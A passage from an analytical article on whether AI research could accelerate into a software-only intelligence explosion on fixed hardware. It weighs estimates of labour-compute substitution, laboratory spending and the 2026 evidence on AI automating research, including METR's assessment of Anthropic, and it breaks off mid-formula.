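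Growing compute could therefore explain much of the progress that Davidson points to. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a large part of the measured gain came from using a few older innovations in ever larger training runs. They show that a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, appears to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers. Such measured progress could continue without new discoveries, so it would not have slowed even if a shortage of large experiments had made discoveries rarer.

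Josephson replies to Davidson that leading laboratories can now run "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. He considers this little compute compared with training GPT-4, but vast compared with what was available a few years earlier or what independent researchers have. Tests of that size may be enough to identify innovations that depend on scale. If so, the mid-sized experiments that mattered became more plentiful even though near-frontier ones became scarcer.

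Davidson's reply therefore answers the strictest form of the sceptic's argument, in which progress depends only on the number of near-frontier experiments. A weaker form still holds, because the number of mid-sized experiments would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Smaller tests would still help a great deal. If researchers learned to rely on tests 0.01 percent the size of the largest run instead of 1 percent, testing would need a hundredth of the compute. But like better research taste, this would be a one-time reduction. To lower e, they would have to keep shrinking the tests with every doubling, and after seven doublings each test would be 1/128 as large, relative to the largest run, as it was at the start.

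### Scale-dependent innovations on fixed hardware

Scale-dependent innovations matter even if testing is easy, because their gains stop growing when the stock of chips is fixed. If a method gives a 22-fold gain at 10^26 FLOP, the gain stays at that level while the largest run stays at 10^26, and further progress must come from new ideas. Forethought calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that training efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with about every 7 months with the actual growth in compute. Even at 10^18 FLOP, almost all of the gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

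Epoch AI argues that existing models of a software-only singularity may greatly overstate the returns to research because they leave this effect out. Better data might not have the same limitation, and Epoch AI thinks it accounts for most of the recent efficiency gains. One example is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. But developers have to train the large model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without producing new ones at the frontier.

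Forethought also suggests that scale-dependence could make a software-only singularity more likely. Each new level of compute may make different algorithms worthwhile, so past progress could be a poor guide to what researchers will find later. If training runs reached 10^32 FLOP before AI systems took over research, those systems might discover many methods that would be useless at 10^27. They could then keep finding new methods for some time with the same chips. Nobody has evidence yet about how many such methods exist.

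## What does the historical record say about researchers and compute?

AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so the historical record alone doesn't show which of the two drove progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives figures for OpenAI since late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models roughly tripled each year. These rates equal about 1.9 doublings a year for compute spending, 1.2 for staff and 1.6 for software efficiency.

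Some of the software doublings probably came from experiments that the new chips made possible, so the same growth in labour would have produced less with a fixed stock of chips. Dividing 1.6 by 1.2 gives an r of 1.3, which is enough for a software-only singularity, but that calculation credits all the progress to staff.

### Correcting r for compute

The size of the correction depends on how much compute contributed. Suppose research input has the Cobb-Douglas form K^α × L^(1 − α), where K is experiment compute and L is labour. If software grows at a steady rate, growth in research input must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so

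r = software doublings ÷ [α × compute doublings + (1 − α) × labour doublings]

When hardware is fixed, only labour grows, and progress accelerates only if (1 − α) × r is above 1. This product equals the labour-only estimate of 1.3 times labour's share of the growth in research input. The table applies the formula to the OpenAI figures, and its last column replaces the threefold yearly gain in software with Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold.

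| Weight of compute (α) | r for both inputs together | Returns on fixed hardware | Returns on fixed hardware if software improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| 2/3 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.7 |

Returns on fixed hardware fall below 1 if α exceeds 0.16 with threefold progress, or 0.53 with tenfold progress. The article's central estimate for α is two thirds, which is above both limits.

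The rate of software progress therefore matters as much as α. Replacing the threefold estimate with Epoch AI's tenfold one only doubles r in this formula, because tenfold progress is about twice as many doublings as threefold. Epoch AI says r should rise several-fold. It also suspects that progress has sped up recently, in which case the tenfold rate shouldn't be combined with input growth from earlier years. Epoch AI reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the statistical model behind the threefold estimate could overstate the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

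Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r differently, measuring research input by the number of papers published in a field. Their central estimate for computer vision was about 1.4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* applies this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and its central estimates are above 1 for all three. The 90 percent range for language models is also entirely above 1, but all the estimates are very uncertain.

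Counting papers doesn't avoid the compute problem, because researchers need both time and chips to produce a paper. The same deduction therefore applies, and an α of two thirds brings all these estimates below 1.

Correcting other errors would raise the estimate of r. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information around a layer of the network and owe a lot to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. Figures for AI companies also leave out academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the growth in inputs without changing the growth in software, and so raise r.

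### Greenblatt's decomposition

Greenblatt made a similar calculation for the whole field of language models. He estimates that software improves 3- to 4-fold a year while research hardware grows about 4-fold. The number of people working on these models has roughly tripled each year, but he counts this as a doubling because their average quality has fallen. He then lowers this to 1.6-fold to allow for duplicated work.

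Greenblatt estimates the contributions of labour and hardware from his own guesses and researchers' poll answers. He concludes that researchers with a tenth of their present compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. In the Cobb-Douglas form, this gives an α of 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. By this estimate, labour has the larger weight, but hardware has grown so much faster that it accounts for two thirds of the yearly growth in research input.

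Greenblatt's original arithmetic favoured a software-only singularity, but a reader found a mistake in it and Greenblatt accepted the correction. The corrected returns on fixed hardware are 0.90 if software improves 3.5-fold a year and 0.99 if it improves 4-fold. If having a tenth of the compute would instead make researchers three times slower, the returns at 3.5-fold progress fall to 0.72.

These figures measure doublings of training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends on how much research labour the same chips can supply. Greenblatt first guessed that the two grow at nearly the same rate. After a comment from Davidson, he thought that doubling training efficiency might quadruple labour, because better training makes AI researchers more capable and also means they need less compute to run. That would raise the returns from 0.90 to 1.8. Nobody can yet measure how training efficiency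 converts into labour, but this conversion factor changes the answer more than any plausible revision of the historical growth rates. Greenblatt put the probability that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50 percent.

Davidson makes a much smaller deduction for compute. He starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raises it to about 4 to allow for gains in capability and improvements after the main training run. For the missing growth in experiment compute, he then subtracts only a quarter, which leaves 3. His reason is that rising compute never increased the number of near-frontier experiments, since the largest training runs grew along with it. An α of two thirds would instead take away two thirds of the estimate. (Davidson makes a separate deduction for new algorithms that researchers discover only because they have larger machines.)

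### What researchers say about compute limits

Researchers' judgements tend to confirm that compute matters, but they barely constrain the maximum speed of research. The answer that research would be 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute fits the CES function with many values of ρ, provided α changes too. If ρ is −1, α has to be 0.17 and the maximum is 6 times the current speed. The maximum rises to about 22 times if ρ is −0.4 and about 208 times if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is 0, there is no maximum. Researchers who are asked about losing compute can imagine something close to their own experience, whereas a software-only singularity depends on what happens when labour becomes thousands of times more abundant.

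Forethought's interviewees considered abundant labour, but their range of 2 to 20 times today's pace is consistent with either a low or a moderately high ceiling.

Alongside Alex Paino's remark about innovations that fail at scale, Epoch AI mentions reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers could have thought of both with small models, and in some cases did, but they had to scale them up to see whether they would work. This supports the view that testing is a separate stage that extra labour doesn't shorten, but it doesn't show whether later generations of researchers would need equally large tests.

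### Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu try to measure the substitution between labour and compute from the decisions of AI companies. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest combination of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. The CES function then implies

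ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

σ is therefore the slope of a line. It shows by what percentage compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, companies buy about three times as much compute per employee if σ is 0.5, ten times as much if it is 1, and a hundred times as much if it is 2. The estimate allows each company its own constant, to remove permanent differences in productivity between them.

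Most of the data required some guesswork:

- Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees.
- Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018). Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, news reports and salary websites.
- The price of compute is the cloud rental price, in dollars per FLOP, of the chips each company was probably using.
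- Research compute is one third of the training compute of the models each company released that year. The fraction comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply it to every company and year.

With compute measured in FLOP, the estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Using simulation to account for errors in the data as well raises the standard error to 0.66. A σ this far above 1 means that labour and compute are substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not cap algorithmic progress.

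They then replace FLOP with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they take to be research compute divided by training compute. (They also include a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, but it doesn't affect the estimate as long as it stays constant.) The new estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more labour wouldn't help without more near-frontier experiments, and the maximum speed would be 1, today's pace. Using the larger standard error, two standard errors above the estimate is about 0.7, the value Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing.

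### Why the two estimates disagree

The same decisions can produce both results. Suppose a company's wages and staff numbers stay constant while the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth of what it was. The company then uses 400 times as much research compute per employee, and its largest training run also grows 400-fold. A tenfold change in relative prices has led to a 400-fold change in the ratio of compute to staff, which implies a σ of 2.6.

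However, a near-frontier experiment now takes 400 times as many FLOP at a tenth of the price per FLOP, so it costs 40 times as much. The company still runs exactly as many of these experiments per employee as before. It hasn't replaced any of them with labour despite the higher price, so σ is 0. The disagreement is entirely about whether researchers need a certain number of FLOP or a certain number of experiments that keep pace with the largest model.

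Whitfill and Wu point out that if FLOP were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. It changes a lot, which seems to favour the near-frontier version. But they calculated research compute as a fixed fraction of training compute, so adding training compute was bound to explain most of the variation in research compute, whether or not large experiments matter. The fixed fraction also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true fraction changed over time.

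They also repeated the analysis with different data and methods. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which allow for data errors in every row except the last.

| Version | σ with compute in FLOP | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
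| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Wages predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the estimate of σ in the first column falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they change how they calculate compute prices. That is below the threshold of 1, although with a standard error of 0.12 the true value could be 1. A σ of 0.89 would still allow a large acceleration, with a maximum speed of about 325 if α is one half, or about 30 if α is two thirds.

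The last row addresses the possibility that new research methods made employees more productive and also helped them use more chips. Wages and compute per employee would then rise together even if labor and compute could not replace each other. Whitfill and Wu therefore use only the part of the wage data that local wages for skilled workers predict. Local wages predict the ratio of wages to compute prices well in the first version but only weakly in the second, so this check is less informative about near-frontier experiments.

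The main remaining weakness is that the data cover only four companies, whose compute rose steadily for most of the period. Another weakness is treating all labour as identical, because the companies could hire more people but not people who thought fifty times as fast.

### What the estimates imply for a fixed stock of chips

In the report's notation, Whitfill and Wu derive these conditions for explosive growth on fixed hardware:

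| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ(1 − α) > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition would hold only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If ideas did become easier to find, even a constant human workforce could produce an explosion.

But their first version keeps research compute fixed in FLOP and doesn't let better software reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson has objected that if each software doubling halves the compute per experiment, the number of experiments doubles along with the number of AI researchers. The CES function doubles when both of its inputs double, whatever σ is, so the condition becomes λ > β, which is the original r > 1.

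This reply doesn't work for near-frontier experiments, because the number researchers can run depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, and better software doesn't change that ratio. The historical estimate of σ therefore can't settle the question unless we also know how e, the growth in compute needed per test, behaves.

### What AI companies spend on experiments

Spending figures show how much compute companies choose to buy for research at current prices. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion running its models for users. The $5 billion combines $3 billion that reports describe as training with $2 billion described as research. The reports gave the research cost as $1 billion a year, spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumes to be two.

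Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models, and that figure is rough. For GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch AI considers it plausible that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a total of about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

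| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released, as well as experiments. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failure, so experiments account for a smaller share of the actual FLOP than of the spending.

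Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Without its video models, MiniMax's share for final runs would be about 12 percent, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is a lower bound because the total still includes video research.

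These figures also cast doubt on the one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data. They suggest that most of what OpenAI's accounts called training was not final training runs, so research may have used several times as much compute as those runs. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ aren't biased, because the constant absorbs the error. They would be biased if the true ratio changed over the years, and data on three companies, each observed once, can't show whether it did.

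Later figures are higher but less detailed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025.

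Anthropic published its spending in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. That is about five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers, even though it says customer demand exceeded its available compute. The filing doesn't separate experiments from final training runs.

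Companies would hardly spend this much on compute if more of it added little to research. The figures are less useful for calculating α, because the result depends on which spending is counted. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compares $1 billion of research compute at OpenAI in 2024 with $700 million of salaries, which makes compute's share 59 percent. With a broader measure of research that also includes employees' equity, it gets about 75 percent. If all $4.5 billion outside the final runs counted as research compute, the share against the same salaries would be 87 percent, though including equity would lower it. A high α shows that compute matters at today's mix of inputs, but not how well abundant labour could replace it.

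### Compute as the only research input

Other economists simplify the problem by leaving labour out. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute alone drives software progress. With E for experiment compute, the growth law becomes

growth rate of software = constant × E^λ × S^(−β)

If E grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows r times as fast as E. On a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of software falls towards zero, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and colleagues say that their assumption rules out a software-only singularity. They justify it as plausible and because it simplifies the model, so their results are not evidence that labour is unimportant.

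The purpose of the model is to forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. They assume that it depends on effective compute, and estimate that 1 percent more effective compute lengthens it by about 0.45 percent. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate:

growth rate of time horizon = 0.45 × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

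Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues combine this relationship with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

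One test of part of the model compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines with similar slopes, over about four orders of magnitude. The lines showed signs of flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays grow, and AI becomes able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

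This test covers only the step from effective compute to time horizon. The step from experiments to better software, which matters for a software-only singularity, remains an assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't distinguish their model from others with the same relationship between compute and time horizon.

The historical trend may also have changed. The model assumes that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a later correction lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Unless compute growth accelerated as much, the time horizon no longer grows in fixed proportion to compute, and forecasts based on that proportion are less reliable.

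An appendix adds labour back, using the Cobb-Douglas form and the r of about 0.95 that follows from the OpenAI figures. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by 45 percent instead of 50. The appendix gives labour a weight of two thirds, whereas *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimated that weight for compute. Exchanging the weights hardly changes the result, and it would hardly change the forecasts either, because they assume that human staff grow only 1.6-fold a year. But if an automated workforce grew a thousandfold, research input would rise tenfold even with a weight of one third for labour.

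### Experiments to measure σ directly

The effects of researchers and compute are hard to separate cleanly using companies' past decisions, but experiments could vary the two deliberately. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves an algorithm. In AI companies, the best researchers probably also get the most chips, and random assignment would remove that correlation.

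Nobody can hire a thousand times as many researchers for a trial, but cutting compute to a thousandth produces the same ratio of labour to compute. In the CES function, the effect of adding researchers can be calculated from the effect of cutting compute. The table shows how much cutting compute slows research if α is one half.

| ρ | σ | Slowdown with 1/10 of the compute | Slowdown with 1/1,000 of the compute |
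|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 3.6 times | 96 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.1 times | 206 times |
| −1 | 0.50 | 5.5 times | 500 times |

In a trial with a tenfold cut, it would be hard to distinguish a 3.2-fold slowdown from a 4.1-fold one because researchers differ so much in skill and luck. A thousandfold cut would put the slowdowns much further apart, but some teams might find no improvement during the trial, and the rest would have had little time to develop methods for working with so few chips. The trial would measure short-run substitution, which economists expect to be weaker than long-run substitution.

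A trial would also need to check the improvements at a larger scale. A team with a small budget might find a method that helps only small models, and its score would overstate what labour can achieve without compute. The article proposes separate scaling experiments to test how often results from small runs hold in large ones, and others to measure how much software progress comes from better training data instead of better algorithms. It concedes that a test at frontier scale requires the compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

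One commenter on the article doubts that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. They would rather study what stops AI systems from automating research tasks, such as difficulty learning from few examples or continuing to learn after training. That research would help show when AI systems could supply the labour, but it would not measure how much compute the labour needs.

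The article also mentions a cheaper option that needs no trial, which is to check whether important innovations come mainly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work. Researchers who move between laboratories with very different amounts of compute would be especially informative, although the best researchers might choose employers that offer them more compute.

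## What has the automation of AI research shown so far?

The historical estimates come from years when people did almost all the research. During 2026, AI systems took over a substantial part of it at the leading laboratories. We can therefore start to check whether research labour grows quickly but progress doesn't, as sceptics of a software-only singularity expect.

Laboratories mostly publish figures on work done by AI, meaning the code that AI systems write and the tasks they complete. A shortage of compute would appear elsewhere, as a gap between research output and the pace of software progress. Research output is everything that people and AI systems together prepare for testing, and the pace of software progress is how quickly the ideas that pass those tests improve the models.

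### Code and tasks

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

The 80 percent figure doesn't show whether more research gets done, since Claude could be writing code that people would otherwise have written. The eightfold increase is more informative, but coding is only part of the job. Suppose it used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI speeds up nothing else. If code and other work combine in the Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, eight times the code raises research output by the square root of 8, or 2.8-fold. For the step from research output to progress, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*,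 uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast.

| Quantity | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Code merged | 8 |
| Research output | 2.8 |
| Pace of software progress | 1.8 |

Compute slows progress in this example, but more of the speedup is lost earlier, between code and research output. The true multiples could be lower, because AI systems may write longer code to do the same thing, and making code easier to write encourages changes of little value. If only half of the merged code were as useful as before, research output would double and progress would be 1.5 times as fast.

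Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Even if Claude did that 26 percent instantly, and the other 74 percent took the same time as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute, which would help show whether experiment compute is growing along with AI labour.

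OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards that goal. None of these figures shows whether labour or compute limited progress.

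### A 52-fold speed-up in training code

Anthropic also reports that Claude made a piece of model-training code run about 52 times as fast. This is direct evidence that AI labour can save chip time, which is one way to replace experiments with thinking.

How much a programmer can speed up code depends on how slow it was to begin with. A laboratory whose code already uses 40 percent of its chips' top speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by running the same operations more efficiently. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code uses less than 2 percent of the chips' top speed or the new code performs fewer operations. Companies that spend billions of dollars on training have probably already removed most inefficiencies that large.

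The task also gives quick feedback. If each trial takes ten minutes, an AI system can try 144 versions in a day and keep the fastest. It couldn't do this with near-frontier experiments that each take a week. A faster program doesn't show whether a new training method will help a large model and, like the other ways to save chip time, it shortens tests only once.

### Open-ended research

Progress on tasks with a clear score may not carry over to choosing what to study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. AI agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results without seeing the papers. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the agents' work.

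Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in two such projects, but the researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the agents made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

Two projects are very little evidence, and laboratories have since trained better models. But the result illustrates how poor judgement can limit research, since more chips would mainly have let the agents run more unproductive experiments. Poor judgement can also look like a shortage of compute, because a laboratory whose AI systems choose experiments badly runs short of chips sooner. Better judgement would solve that problem as well as more chips would.

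According to Salvaggio, one reason for this uneven progress is that developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as code and mathematics. The models improve most at this kind of work, which doesn't include deciding which hypotheses are worth testing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

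METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It dated unreleased models by when most employees got access to them. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

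METR had thought any large acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and progress's dependence on growing compute. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

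The confidence interval covers only errors in the models' scores. As Brinsa explains, changing the assumed distribution of question difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. This may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

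The index could also err in either direction. METR warns that it favours tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and some growth rates seem to have increased further in recent months.

Anthropic's estimates were somewhat lower than METR's. The system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls the card's estimate as at least 1.5 (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). A later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. All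 these numbers lie inside METR's confidence interval, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the acceleration had reached a factor of 2.

That factor matters to Anthropic's safety policy. In August, the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2 and included a higher value as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

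Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's agreement with Anthropic let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should for a question this important. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to combine the evidence they saw.

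Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. This was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

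Even accurate answers would measure research output rather than progress. Greenblatt's formula implies that 12 times the labour with the same compute would make software progress 3.9 times as fast. If progress was slower than that, the formula might give compute too little weight, or employees might have overestimated their productivity.

### AI labour or more compute?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one employee told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor.

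The index measures what models can do, so it rises with larger training runs as well as with better software. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and the whole acceleration came from software, then software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused 80 percent of the software speedup, AI alone would have made software progress about 2.4 times as fast.

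The maximum speed cannot be lower than a speed already reached with the same compute, so a factor of 2.4 would exclude the three lowest ceilings in the earlier CES table (1.5, 2 and 2.3). If the total acceleration is 1.3, METR's low figure, the same calculation gives slightly less than 1.5 and excludes none of them. Ceilings of 5 or 30 remain possible in either case.

This calculation credits AI with the whole 80 percent, which Tadepalli disputes. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so their employer has a strong reason to buy more compute for research and development. He calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration if Anthropic increased this compute in proportion to the gain from AI. Greenblatt's formula roughly explains this result. When labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55 percent of the combined effect on a logarithmic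 scale, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

METR's finding about training compute does not refute this argument, because experiments can use more chips while training runs keep growing at their old rate. The available spending figures are only suggestive. If Anthropic's fivefold yearly increase in spending on compute for training, research and internal use followed growth of 3.7-fold a year, like OpenAI's, Greenblatt's formula implies that the faster growth would raise the pace of software progress by about 15 percent. That is much less than METR's estimate, but the spending figures combine experiments with final training runs, and Anthropic's earlier growth rate may have been different.

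In a software-only singularity, the stock of chips is fixed, so the part of the acceleration that came from extra chips would not happen. This is true even if AI gets the credit for those chips because Anthropic would not have needed them without so many new ideas. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict compute for research and development.

In a METR interview reported by Brinsa, a researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Labour had limited those experiments. Removing that limit leads to more tests, which need more compute, so this compute could become the bottleneck later even if it isn't now.

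METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's supply of chips is also growing, so having enough experiment compute over the next year doesn't mean that today's chips would be enough for a much larger AI workforce.

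Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded to the assessment in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine. He did not identify compute or labour as the present limit. He argued that describing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other laboratories go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

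### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

AI can speed up a laboratory's research without creating a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. He also interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

How much this counts against a software-only singularity depends on why the loop is weak. Suppose each software doubling produces ε (epsilon) doublings of research output. On a fixed stock of chips, and with the Cobb-Douglas form for labour and compute, the growth law then gives

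loop strength = ε × (1 − α) × r

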